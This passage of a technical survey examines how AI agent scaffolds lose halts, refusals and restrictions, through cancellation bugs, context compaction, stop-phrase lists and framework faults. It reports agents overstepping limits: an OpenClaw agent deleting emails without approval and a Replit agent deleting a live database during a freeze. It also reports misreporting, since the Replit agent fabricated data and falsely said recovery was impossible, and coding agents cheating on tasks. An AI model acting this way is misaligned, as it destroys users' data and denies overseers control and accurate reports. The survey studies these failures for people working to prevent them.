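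The change also means that code can miss a cancellation it needs to record. Gupta's *fix(prebuilt): handle asyncio.CancelledError in ToolNode* describes such a case in LangGraph. When a tool was cancelled, the code that turns errors into messages for the model didn't catch the exception. This left a tool call with no result in the conversation, which caused an error at the next call to the model.

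Gupta proposed catching the cancellation and returning the message "Tool execution was cancelled." This would repair the conversation but turn a halt into an ordinary tool error. In Gupta's test script, the program cancels the task, and the task returns a result instead of ending. An agent could then continue to its next step and call the tool again, much as Hive and Elasticsearch reran cancelled jobs. A safer fix would save the message and then raise the cancellation again. The proposal was still open in March 2026.

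### Child processes that outlive a stop command

An exception cannot stop work in another process. A scaffold that has started a shell command must ask the operating system to end it, and on Linux and macOS, ending one process does not automatically end the processes it started. Suppose an agent runs this script:

```
delete-old-records.sh &      # starts a second process
wait                         # the script waits for it to finish
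```

Suppose an agent runs a script that starts a deletion in a second process. When the user presses stop, the scaffold ends the process running the script, but the deletion can continue with no connection to the agent. The scaffold may then correctly report that the command it started has ended while the deletion is still running. A surviving child process is one possible cause when a stop command fails, as has happened in public incidents.

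Programmers can reduce this risk by starting each command in its own process group and sending the stop signal to the whole group, but a child process that moves to another group won't receive the signal. Containers and virtual machines give firmer control because the scaffold can shut down the whole environment the command runs in.

Signals in the other direction can fail for the same reason. A Claude Code hook may start a background process to decide whether to allow a call, then exit before the decision is ready. Claude Code stops reading the hook's output shortly after the hook exits, so any denial the background process prints after that has no effect.

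### What a Model Context Protocol cancellation guarantees

When a tool runs on an outside server, the scaffold usually cannot end the tool's process and has to ask the server to stop. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets the rules. If the server runs on the same computer and communicates through standard input and output, the client sends a short message:

```
{ "method": "notifications/cancelled",
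  "params": { "requestId": "123",
              "reason": "User requested cancellation" } }
```

The server should stop the work when it receives a cancellation message, but the rules allow it to ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished, or cannot cancel that kind of work. The message is a notification, so the server sends no confirmation. The server should not respond to a request it cancels, and the client should ignore any response that arrives late.

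As a result, the client may have no record of what happened. Suppose a user cancels a request to delete 100 records. The server may have deleted none, 40 or all of them. If it stops after 40, it should send no response. If it finishes all 100, it may send a response that the client then discards. If a scaffold then reports "cancelled", that means only that it asked the server to stop. It would have to check the records to determine how many were deleted.

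Over HTTP, the client cancels a request by closing the connection on which it is waiting for the response. The server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so it handles a network fault as a halt, whereas the usual mistake is to handle a halt as a fault. A closed connection also carries no reason, so the server cannot tell whether a person pressed stop, the client timed out or the network failed. It therefore cannot treat a person's decision as final and a timeout as retryable.

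According to Model Context Protocol, its Ruby library sends a cancellation over HTTP as a separate request, which may overlap on the network with the request it is meant to cancel. If the cancellation arrives first, the server may ignore it as unknown and then start the work. The client's code raises `CancelledError` whichever request arrives first.

These rules are reasonable for their purpose, because messages can cross on a network and some operations have no safe point at which to stop. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, also lets the receiver decline to cancel, but it requires a response to the original request. The client gets the normal response if the work finished, or an error or a reply that marks the cancellation if the receiver cancelled it. The client cannot force the work to stop, but it can tell whether the receiver accepted the cancellation.

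## Incident records from deployed agents

Only the record of a real failure can show that a program lost a signal, since its rules and source code just show how it might. The most detailed set of such records for an agent comes from Wu, whose personal assistant had 22 silent failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026. Wu built the assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The assistant runs on a single Mac, uses eight model providers, and sends Wu scheduled digests and reports.

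Wu's collection includes only incidents that reached the live system, went undetected for a time while every automatic indicator looked healthy, and ended with a full postmortem (a written reconstruction of a failure and its causes). By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks of its own rules.

### Five classes of silent failure

Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice instead of by which program failed, because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

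| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system or platform | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A macOS text tool stopped at a malformed character, which shut down the monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors swallowed or diluted | 5 | A quota error reached the owner as "502" |
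| False content presented as normal output | 4 | An error message became a report about a crisis that never happened |
| Missed operational steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

### A quota error and an audit that missed crashes

The evening digest that failed with "502" had lost its main model provider earlier. A circuit breaker, which is code that stops sending requests to a failing service, had moved its requests to the backup provider whose free quota had run out. In simplified form, three programs then lost the provider's explanation as follows:

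```
adapter:  send(502, body=provider_reply)   # the reason is still in the body
proxy:    text = str(e)                    # never reads the body
client:   f"HTTP {code}: {reason}"         # "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway"
```

The `reason` in the last line is only HTTP's standard phrase for the status code. The remedy was to use less of the quota or buy more, but someone who read "Bad Gateway" would probably suspect a temporary network fault and wait for it to clear.

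The system also ran a daily audit of its invariants, which are conditions that should always hold. The audit's summary worked roughly like this:

```
failures = count(checks where status == "fail")
if failures == 0: print("all invariants hold")
```

Wu later found a related bug in the program that ran the checks. The program looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but 67 checks, about one in twelve of the total, had their code in a field with a different name. For those checks, the program ran empty code, which always passes. This went on for months, until Wu broke a rule on purpose to test a new check and the check passed anyway.

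### An error message that became news

Another scheduled job reads about 290 notes each night and looks for connections between them. A model first extracts the main points from the notes, and a second model call then looks for themes across those points. One night the job failed as follows:

1. Text that the job had collected from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The character caused an error while a program was writing a request to the model. The program sent an incomplete request and got back status 400, which means that the request was invalid.
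3. A logging function printed the error to standard output, the channel from which the calling script reads results.
4. The script stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as though it were a point from the notes.
5. The second model call, which was supposed to find themes, produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The system sent it to the owner as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. Wu made several repairs and considers adding `>&2` to the logging command the most important. It sends log messages to a separate error channel, so the script can no longer treat them as results.

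Agent software is especially prone to this kind of mistake because models accept any text. A conventional program that expected a list of numbers would probably have stopped when it received "HTTP Error 400" instead. Nothing in the model's prompt marked that text as an error.

### A note that muted every reply

The assistant caused the fourth incident itself. After dealing with an alert, it saved a "task complete" note in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename the software reserves for a periodic check. If the file contains any text, the scaffold tells the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needs attention. The gateway, the program that delivers the agent's messages, removes the acknowledgement before sending a reply.

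For the next 13 hours, the model answered every message from the owner with the acknowledgement. The gateway removed it each time, so the owner received nothing. Each program worked as its developers had intended, but no test covered them together. Any warning to the owner would have had to come through the same replies.

### Fail-plausible output

Wu describes the false crisis report as "fail-plausible", meaning the system turned an internal error into fluent, believable and false output. In a gray failure, monitoring misses the problem, but a fail-plausible system also gives the user a reason to think everything is working. If the digest had failed to arrive, the owner might have looked for the cause.

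Wu puts three more incidents in this class. In one, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as though the assistant had written it. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert. It then told the owner to give a system program access to the whole disk, which the alert had not called for. The misplaced alert could have led the owner to loosen a security restriction.

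In another incident, a model call failed during a weekly review, and backup code sent the owner leftover section headings instead of the review. The code also recorded that a model had written the text, because it always recorded this. The fourth incident began with an accurate list of research papers related to the owner's project. A model concluded from this list that the project must have released a new version, and it announced the release.

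Only the crisis report and the disk-access advice closely fit Wu's definition. No model wrote the false review, and the invented release did not start with an error. The case for treating fail-plausible output as a new kind of failure therefore depends on two incidents in one system. They do show that a model can turn an error into output that no error handler would detect.

### Triggers, amplifiers and concealers

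Each postmortem divides the cause of an incident into three parts. The trigger is the event that started it, such as the malformed character in the crisis report. The amplifier is a design flaw that let the problem spread, such as printing errors to the channel used for results. The concealer is whatever kept people from noticing the problem. In the muted replies incident, the agent's note was the trigger, the reserved file was the amplifier, and the gateway's removal of the acknowledgement was the concealer.

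Three pieces of software hid a nine-hour outage of the gateway. A filter for quiet hours suppressed the alerts, including those on a channel meant for emergencies. A monitoring program logged a warning but did not send it to anyone. A restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway was working.

Wu argues that fixing only the trigger achieves little, because another will appear. For example, an automated edit left eight job scripts without a necessary import (a line that loads a library). Wu had fixed the same mistake in another script two days earlier, but that fix did not address how such mistakes spread or why nobody saw them.

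According to Wu, nearly every incident had a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Wu's rules for writing postmortems required the writers to look for all three. The division is more useful as a checklist for repairs than as a finding about how agents fail.

### How long the failures lasted and who noticed them

Wu reports that the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes the nine-hour outage. The longest silences came from mismatches between parts of the system, where no test ran. The 60-day failure, for example, happened because macOS denied scheduled programs access to an external disk. Complicated code was not the main cause of long silences; bugs inside a program usually surfaced the next time it ran.

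A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. Wu gives only a rough share and does not list who discovered each incident. Unit tests caught almost none, but Wu chose incidents that were silent, which excludes failures that a test caught. The 70% figure also depends on an owner who reads the output closely. If nobody reads an agent's reports, similar failures could last much longer.

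The collection leaves out any failure that was still silent when the study ended, so the longest silences may be missing. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped Wu build the system, write the postmortems and classify the incidents, and it drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Nobody outside the project checked the classifications. Wu discloses all this and has published the postmortems and code, so others can check the figures.

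Most of the incidents Wu describes involve errors and alerts. The denied disk access was a refusal, but it blocked a legitimate backup. The best evidence of agents doing things a person had forbidden comes from users' public accounts.

### Halts and restrictions that failed in public incidents

In three public cases, a halt or standing restriction did not take effect. Each failed for a different reason, and the evidence varies in quality.

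| Incident | Signal | Where it failed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw inbox deletion, February 2026 | An instruction to wait for approval | Probably the shortened conversation history | The user's account |
| OpenClaw inbox deletion, February 2026 | Messages telling the agent to stop | The software's list of stop phrases | OpenClaw's code before a fix |
| Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent | A press of the stop button | The software | A reply to the bug report |
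| Replit database deletion, July 2025 | A freeze on all changes | Probably the model's own choice | The agent's statements |

The last case is not a boundary failure if the instruction reached the model intact, because a model can fail to follow a restriction that the scaffold delivered correctly.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox the agent began deleting emails without approval.

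According to Yue, the real inbox was too large for the model's prompt and triggered compaction, in which a scaffold replaces older messages with a summary. Yue says the agent "lost my original instruction" during that process. If so, the summary left out the restriction.

A later exchange makes this less certain. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." This could mean that the instruction had survived and the model ignored it. But the question reminded the agent of the rule, and a model will often agree with a user who says it made a mistake. The text of the summary would show whether the instruction survived.

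In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Yue's explanation was plausible. They gave an agent 460 emails, asked it to suggest which ones to delete, and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. No software check prevented deletion, so the emails were safe only if the model followed the instruction.

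When a conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), the scaffold compacted it. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletions. The researchers produced 20 compacted conversations and continued each five times, with a different message each time, for 100 sessions in total.

| Stage of the experiment | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
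|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions and kept it in 25. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries.

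In the 13 sessions where the agent deleted something after a reminder, the instruction was in its prompt. In one, it asked the user for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The experiment supports Yue's account of how the deletion could have happened, but it also shows that a model can break the rule even when the rule is in its prompt.

### Why summaries drop restrictions

A summary written during compaction is meant to help the agent continue its task. The goal, the progress so far and the next steps help it do that, but the agent can continue without knowing what it must not do. Losing a restriction may even make the work appear to go more smoothly.

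Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the effect of compaction on seven models. Each model received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did some unrelated work, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the full conversation in the prompt, no model broke its rule. After compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of trials, with rates ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for two others.

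A long conversation can also make a model overlook a rule that is still there, so Chen tried to separate this effect from the effect of losing the rule, using one of the models. That model never broke the rule in a long conversation that the scaffold had not compacted. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. For that model, the missing rule explains the violations better than the length of the conversation does.

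Compaction increased violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but increased violations of widely shared safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, by only 6 points. Models often refuse requests that violate such norms without being told to. A legal hold on particular invoices is a company-specific rule, because a model can't know about it unless the prompt mentions it.

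Chen also found that violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user during the conversation, but did not rise when it was in the system message, the standing instructions that many scaffolds keep outside the summary. These tests used very short summaries, which made the problem worse. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%.

Researchers disagree about how often summaries lose restrictions. Wang and colleagues added constraints to long conversations covering chat, tool use and research tasks, and found that summaries kept only 17% of them. They mostly tested smaller open models, and they built many of the conversations by joining separate chats on similar topics, which may have made each constraint look less relevant. Constraints near the end of a conversation survived more often than those at the beginning, where users tend to state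 their rules.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a much higher survival rate in real coding sessions. They examined 44 sessions with Claude Code that contained 269 user instructions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The loss depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
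|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Even in this more realistic sample, summaries dropped more than a third of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature request by rereading the code it has written, but a restriction may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the agents then violated the dropped restrictions.

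Repeated compaction makes the loss worse because each summary draws on the one before. In a separate experiment, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

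The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules did not start it. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may sometimes cause the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

Ordinary error handling can also erase a restriction. The code change *fix: cancel compaction instead of truncating history when summarization fails* describes a bug in OpenClaw's compaction. If the software could not produce a summary, for example because the model returned an error, it inserted "Summary unavailable" and deleted the older messages anyway. This removed any restriction in those messages, however good the model was. The fixed version cancels compaction and keeps the full history.

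### Stop messages that the software did not recognise

Yue also tried to stop the agent by phone while it was deleting emails. According to Willison's description of the screenshots, Yue sent it three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm: "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, and Yue ran to the computer to stop it.

OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* explains why these messages may have failed. Before this change, OpenClaw treated a message as a halt only if it was the command `/stop` or exactly matched one of six words. In simplified form:

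```
stop_words = {"stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit", "interrupt"}
if lower(trim(message)) in stop_words: abort_run()
else: pass_to_agent(message)
```

"Stop" on its own would have matched, but none of Yue's three messages did. If Yue was using a version with this list, the software passed them to the model as ordinary text, which downgraded a person's halt to a message for the model to interpret.

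The text may also have reached the model late. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, which describes a later version, explains that a message sent during a run normally waits until the current tool calls finish. Other settings hold it until the whole run ends. One of the agent's commands included a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. If that loop ran within one tool call, it could have deleted many emails before the model received any of Yue's messages. The screenshots do not show whether the messages were still waiting or the model had received them and continued anyway.

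OpenClaw (2026) released a longer list of stop phrases on 25 February, two days after Yue's post. The new list includes "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the software now ignores punctuation after a stop phrase. In the original code change, a test confirmed that "do not do that" would not stop the agent, perhaps because a user might say it about a single step. According to the release notes, that exact phrase now stops the agent.

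The match still has to be exact. "Please stop" halts the agent, but "please stop deleting my email" is not among the phrases listed in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. Exact matching keeps an instruction such as "stop when you reach March" from ending the run too early. However, people in an emergency are unlikely to remember the approved phrases, and a stop button would avoid that problem.

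Stopping a background process takes a separate step. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end it, so the halt depends on the agent's cooperation. This is a poor arrangement if the user wants to stop the process because the agent is misbehaving.

### A stop button that did not stop the agent

In *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that pressing stop no longer stopped the agent while it was waiting at a terminal command. The user was told that this was a known issue and that the team was working on a fix. The suggested workarounds were to close the terminal by hand, restart Cursor or, as a last resort, close the chat.

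The reply came from the people responsible for the product, so it is good evidence that the fault was in the software. It does not identify the line of code or the number of users affected. The workarounds suggest that the terminal command and the agent could each keep running after the user pressed stop, much as child processes can keep running after a stop command.

### The Replit database deletion

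In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems.

The agent's statements suggest that the freeze had reached the model. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent said that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. If that is accurate, the model received the restriction and broke it, so the incident does not belong with the boundary failures. The software also had no check that blocked the deletion, which is a different problem from losing a check's refusal.

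However, the agent's account of the incident was unreliable. According to SFist, Lemkin said that the agent fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that could also reverse database changes. A model's explanation after the event may be no more accurate than this claim about recovery. To establish whether the freeze instruction was still in the prompt when the agent deleted the database, an investigator would need the exact text the scaffold sent to the model at that moment.

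## Execution traces and bug reports compared across agent frameworks

The public accounts of the OpenClaw and Replit deletions lack full execution traces, but researchers who run agents on benchmark tasks can collect hundreds of traces and look for the step where a requirement or warning disappeared. Bug reports for agent frameworks, the code libraries that many developers use to build scaffolds, can show which coding mistakes cause these losses.

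### Code that passed its tests but was still insecure

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. Eighty-five came from SecurityEval, which asks for a secure version of insecure code, and 65 from CVEfixes, a collection of real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen and AgentCoder divide the work among several agents, while Mini SWE-Agent, Aider and OpenHands each use one. All seven ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. After dropping 20 runs that produced no valid output, the researchers had 1,030 traces.

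They defined a silent failure as code that parses correctly and passes the available functional tests but still has a security flaw. In one task, the original code built a shell command from outside input, which could let an attacker run commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. The tests used only harmless input, so the code passed.

Bai and colleagues looked for such cases by running Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems. They also calculated a risk score, which rises when outside input and a dangerous operation appear in the same code. These checks flagged 252 traces, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures.

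The researchers classified each failure by its type, the agent role that first showed the flaw, the stage of work and the location in the code. There were three types:

| Type | What the agent did | Cases | Most common location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a necessary protection | 82 (48.2%) | Calls to unsafe functions |
| Introduction | Added a flaw that the original code did not have | 52 (30.6%) | Configuration |
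| Inadequacy | Added a protection that an attacker could get around | 36 (21.2%) | Handling of input |

Inadequate protections had the highest average risk score, at 17.7, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introduced flaws. Bai and colleagues suggest that a visible but weak protection can also mislead reviewers into thinking the problem is fixed.

### From an incomplete plan to a passing test

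One trace concerned a program that reads files for its users. A planner agent divided the task into reading a file and formatting the response. It left out a necessary restriction, that users should be able to reach files in only one folder. An engineer agent followed the plan and joined the user's text to the folder's path, roughly like this:

```
path = "/public/" + user_text
return read_file(path)
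```

If the user enters `../private/keys.txt`, the two dots move up a level and the program reads a file outside the public folder. A reviewer agent approved the program after checking whether it did everything it was supposed to do, but not whether it handled paths safely. The code then passed its functional tests. Such tests usually request a file the user is allowed to read, so they wouldn't detect the flaw.

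The trace contains the plan, the code and the review, so the researchers could attribute the omission to the planner. A reader who saw only the finished code would probably blame the engineer. However, the planner had received no warning that it could have discarded.

CVEfixes tasks are closer to a lost safety signal, because their prompts named the vulnerability to fix. In 22 of the 82 omissions, the agent left out an entire security control that the task required, and most of those 22 came from CVEfixes.

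### Where omissions began and how they spread

The next table shows where each of the 170 flaws first appeared.

| Where the flaw first appeared | Omissions | Inadequate protections | Introduced flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent: planning | 22 | 9 | 0 | 31 |
| Multi-agent: design | 22 | 6 | 28 | 56 |
| Multi-agent: writing the code | 10 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Multi-agent: cases involving a testing agent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
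| Single-agent: writing the code | 28 | 16 | 11 | 55 |

In the multi-agent systems, 44 of the 54 omissions began before any agent had written code. Later agents built on the incomplete plan or design and rarely asked what was missing. Single-agent systems have no handoffs between roles, so the researchers attributed every flaw in those systems to the one agent that wrote the code. The traces therefore can't show whether one agent is less likely than a team to lose a requirement while planning.

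The three most common multi-agent patterns account for 87 of the 115 cases, and in all three a reviewer agent failed to stop the flaw. These counts don't show how often reviewers miss flaws, because a run in which a reviewer caught a flaw and another agent fixed it would not have counted as a silent failure.

Silent failures made up 16.5% of all traces. They occurred in about 19% of the planned multi-agent runs and 12% of the planned single-agent runs. These rates are a poor way to compare security, because a run that failed its tests could not count as a silent failure. A framework that often produced broken code would therefore have fewer chances to fail silently. Bai and colleagues also chose many of the tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already noticed, so the rates do not estimate how often coding agents in general fail this way.

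All 27 cases in which an architect agent's design added a new flaw came from ChatDev and MetaGPT. Both frameworks produce configuration files and other material beyond the requested fix, and neither had an agent assigned to check all of it for security.

On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same kind of vulnerability, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. The cause may be the model or the wording of the tasks, since both were the same for every framework.

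### Information withheld between agents

An agent may also fail to pass on information that another agent needs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for this and other problems in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Six experts first studied about 150 traces and defined 14 kinds of failure, a classification known as MAST. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. Judged against expert labels, o1 found 77% of the failures, and 83% of its labels were correct.

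In one trace, a supervisor agent needed to log in to an account. A phone agent had information about the required username format but did not pass it on, and the supervisor did not ask. The supervisor kept trying to log in and failed each time, but the failures were only a weak sign of what was wrong.

Withheld information made up only 0.85% of the failures in MAST, agents ignoring another agent's input 1.9%, and loss of earlier context 2.8%. The percentages for the 14 kinds of failure add up to 100, so each is a share of all labelled failures, not of traces. Cemri and colleagues warn that these three problems can look alike in a trace, so their combined share of about 5.6% is a safer figure than 0.85%. The agents wrote to each other in ordinary language within one framework, so a standard message format would probably not have solved the problem.

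Weak final checks were more common, with missing or incomplete checks making up 8.2% of failures and incorrect checks another 9.1%. Many checking agents were prompted to check thoroughly but looked only for superficial problems, such as code that did not compile or leftover "TODO" comments. ChatDev produced a chess program that passed its review without being tested against the rules of chess. Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved ChatDev's success rate on one set of programming tasks by 15.6%.

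The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all from early 2025 or earlier. Current models are far more capable and may share information more reliably, so the MAST percentages should not be applied to them.

### What later trace studies have added

A problem can be common in failed runs without causing the failures. Repeated steps were the most common problem in MAST, at 15.7%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to newer models and found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful traces and 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem.

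Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, also compared failures with successes, using debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. A model labelled the problems in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and 500 that ended with a correct one.

| Problem | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
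|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |
| Errors in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made reasoning errors as often as failed ones, but they corrected them more often. In many failed debates, an agent gave a correct answer or a useful correction that the others did not adopt. Increasing the group from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

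When agents ignore another agent's correction, a warning is lost, but this is usually not a boundary failure, because the correction was in their prompts. The debates mostly used small and medium-sized open models. Controlled experiments on agent teams can test more directly whether a warning changes what agents do.

Other researchers have built tools to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several, including AgenTracer, a model trained partly on traces in which its developers had planted faults. Bai and colleagues point out that such tools need a visible failure to work back from. A run that passed all its tests would have no visible failure to trace.

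### Bugs in the frameworks themselves

Trace studies often attribute a failure to an agent when the code around it may be the cause. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 bugs that developers had fixed in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. The collection ends in August 2025.

More than half of the bugs (54%) caused a crash or an error message. In 20 cases (4.9%), the framework ran steps in the wrong order, skipped some, stopped too early or continued when it should have stopped. In another 14 (3.4%), it silently ignored a user's setting. In one bug, a manager agent in SmolAgents returned its answer before collecting the results of all the tasks running in parallel. If one of the slower tasks had ended in a refusal, it would have arrived too late to affect the answer.

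The study has no separate category for error handling or retries, but three of its causes are close to lost messages:

- Ten bugs involved context that did not pass correctly between steps, agents or components. In LangGraph, for instance, part of a workflow could not read the context of the larger workflow that contained it.
- Ten involved optional parameters that never reached the code that needed them. Zhang and colleagues note that these bugs rarely produce an error message.
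- Six involved mistakes in the conversation history, such as missing messages or messages with the wrong sender role.

Together these make up 6.4% of the bugs, but that figure is only a rough guide to how often frameworks lose messages. Some of the 26 bugs mixed up information instead of losing it, and bugs in broader categories, such as "wrong control flow", may also have lost signals.

*PROBE* (2026) compares bugs that software maintainers fixed with bugs that coding agents reported. Swallowed or mislabelled errors made up 1.7% of the bugs that maintainers fixed and an average of 2.6% of those that agents reported. The agents' share varied from 1.4% to 4.9% between runs, so the difference may not mean much. Both figures are far below the 13% of calls that dropped an error code in the Linux study, but they are shares of bugs, not of calls. The Linux researchers checked every relevant call,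 whereas maintainers mostly fix bugs that someone has noticed, and a swallowed error is easy to miss.

### Faults in Model Context Protocol servers

Servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol have a similar range of bugs. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) read 833 reports of developer-confirmed faults. The largest group, 192 reports (23%), concerned how servers describe tools, run them and return their results. It includes cases where a server reported success although the tool had failed, but also many unrelated to lost signals, such as tools missing from a server's list.

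Several of the reports describe a signal that changed or had no effect:

- In the FastMCP library, a request for a prompt that did not exist caused a "not found" error. Another layer of the software changed this to "internal error", which a client might reasonably treat as a temporary fault and retry.
- In LangGraph's JavaScript version, a command to stop a stream did not end it.
- A server from CircleCI printed ordinary text on the channel reserved for protocol messages, which interfered with the messages. A misplaced log line caused the false crisis report in Wu's system in much the same way.

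Owotogbe and colleagues also surveyed 55 developers of these servers. Of these, 67% had encountered faults in how a server returned a tool's results, 40% missing permission checks, and 29% failed cancellations. Fewer than one in 20 invited developers responded, and those who had experienced problems may have been more willing to answer.

The 23% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all server faults that involve tools, because the researchers deliberately chose projects with many fault reports, and public reports leave out problems that companies fix privately. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examines another 407 reports. Its advice to developers includes checking that responses have the expected form and keeping log output separate from protocol messages, which would help with the kinds of faults described above.

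### A list of exceptions that leaves out refusals

To handle errors more carefully, developers need to classify them. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 types of exception in agent systems. They grouped the exceptions by the part of the system involved, such as the goal, the memory, a tool or another agent, and by whether they arise during planning or execution.

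Some of the 36 types on the list are ways of losing a signal. They include missing information and communication problems, under "other agent", and errors that spread from one step to the next, under "task flow". The list also includes "stopping too early", but it has no type for a refusal, a denied permission or an instruction to stop.

A handler based on this list would probably classify a 403 reply as an "API invocation exception" or a "tool invocation exception". A timeout could be classified the same way, so the handler would need another check to avoid retrying a request that the server had refused.

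### Error handling in code written by AI

AI models now write much of the code in scaffolds, so their programming habits could affect how often signals get lost. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined 302,579 code changes by AI assistants in 6,299 public projects. It found 41,374 places where the new code handled exceptions too broadly, 8.5% of all the problems the changes introduced. AI-written code often contains the kind of handler that can catch a refusal by accident, though we can't tell from the count how many of these handlers ever would.

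It is less clear that AI models handle exceptions worse than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) lists improper exception handling among the typical weaknesses of human-written Java. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI-written code was less robust than human code overall, but the gap was smaller for exception handling than for the conditions that control which code runs.

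Some models also write code that raises exceptions that are too general. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found this among the most common problems in code by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. Retry code can then fail to recognize a denied permission, as happened in Hadoop. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Tests often don't run the error-handling code that agents write. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Moran (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Error-handling code was consistently the least tested part, and tests missed up to 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python. Most of this code could therefore contain a mistake like `except AnyError: pass` without any test failing.

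### What traces and benchmark tasks leave out

A trace can show that a restriction was in one agent's prompt and missing from the next, but only if the software recorded both prompts. Hidden retries, like those in Li's experiment, would not appear in a trace that recorded only what the model received. Twelve of the 409 framework bugs produced incomplete or incorrect traces. One of them left the available tools out of AutoGen's log of a model call, so a reader could not tell whether the model had a safer option. In the part of the frameworks that includes monitoring, only 31% of bug fixes came with a test, the lowest share for any part of the code.

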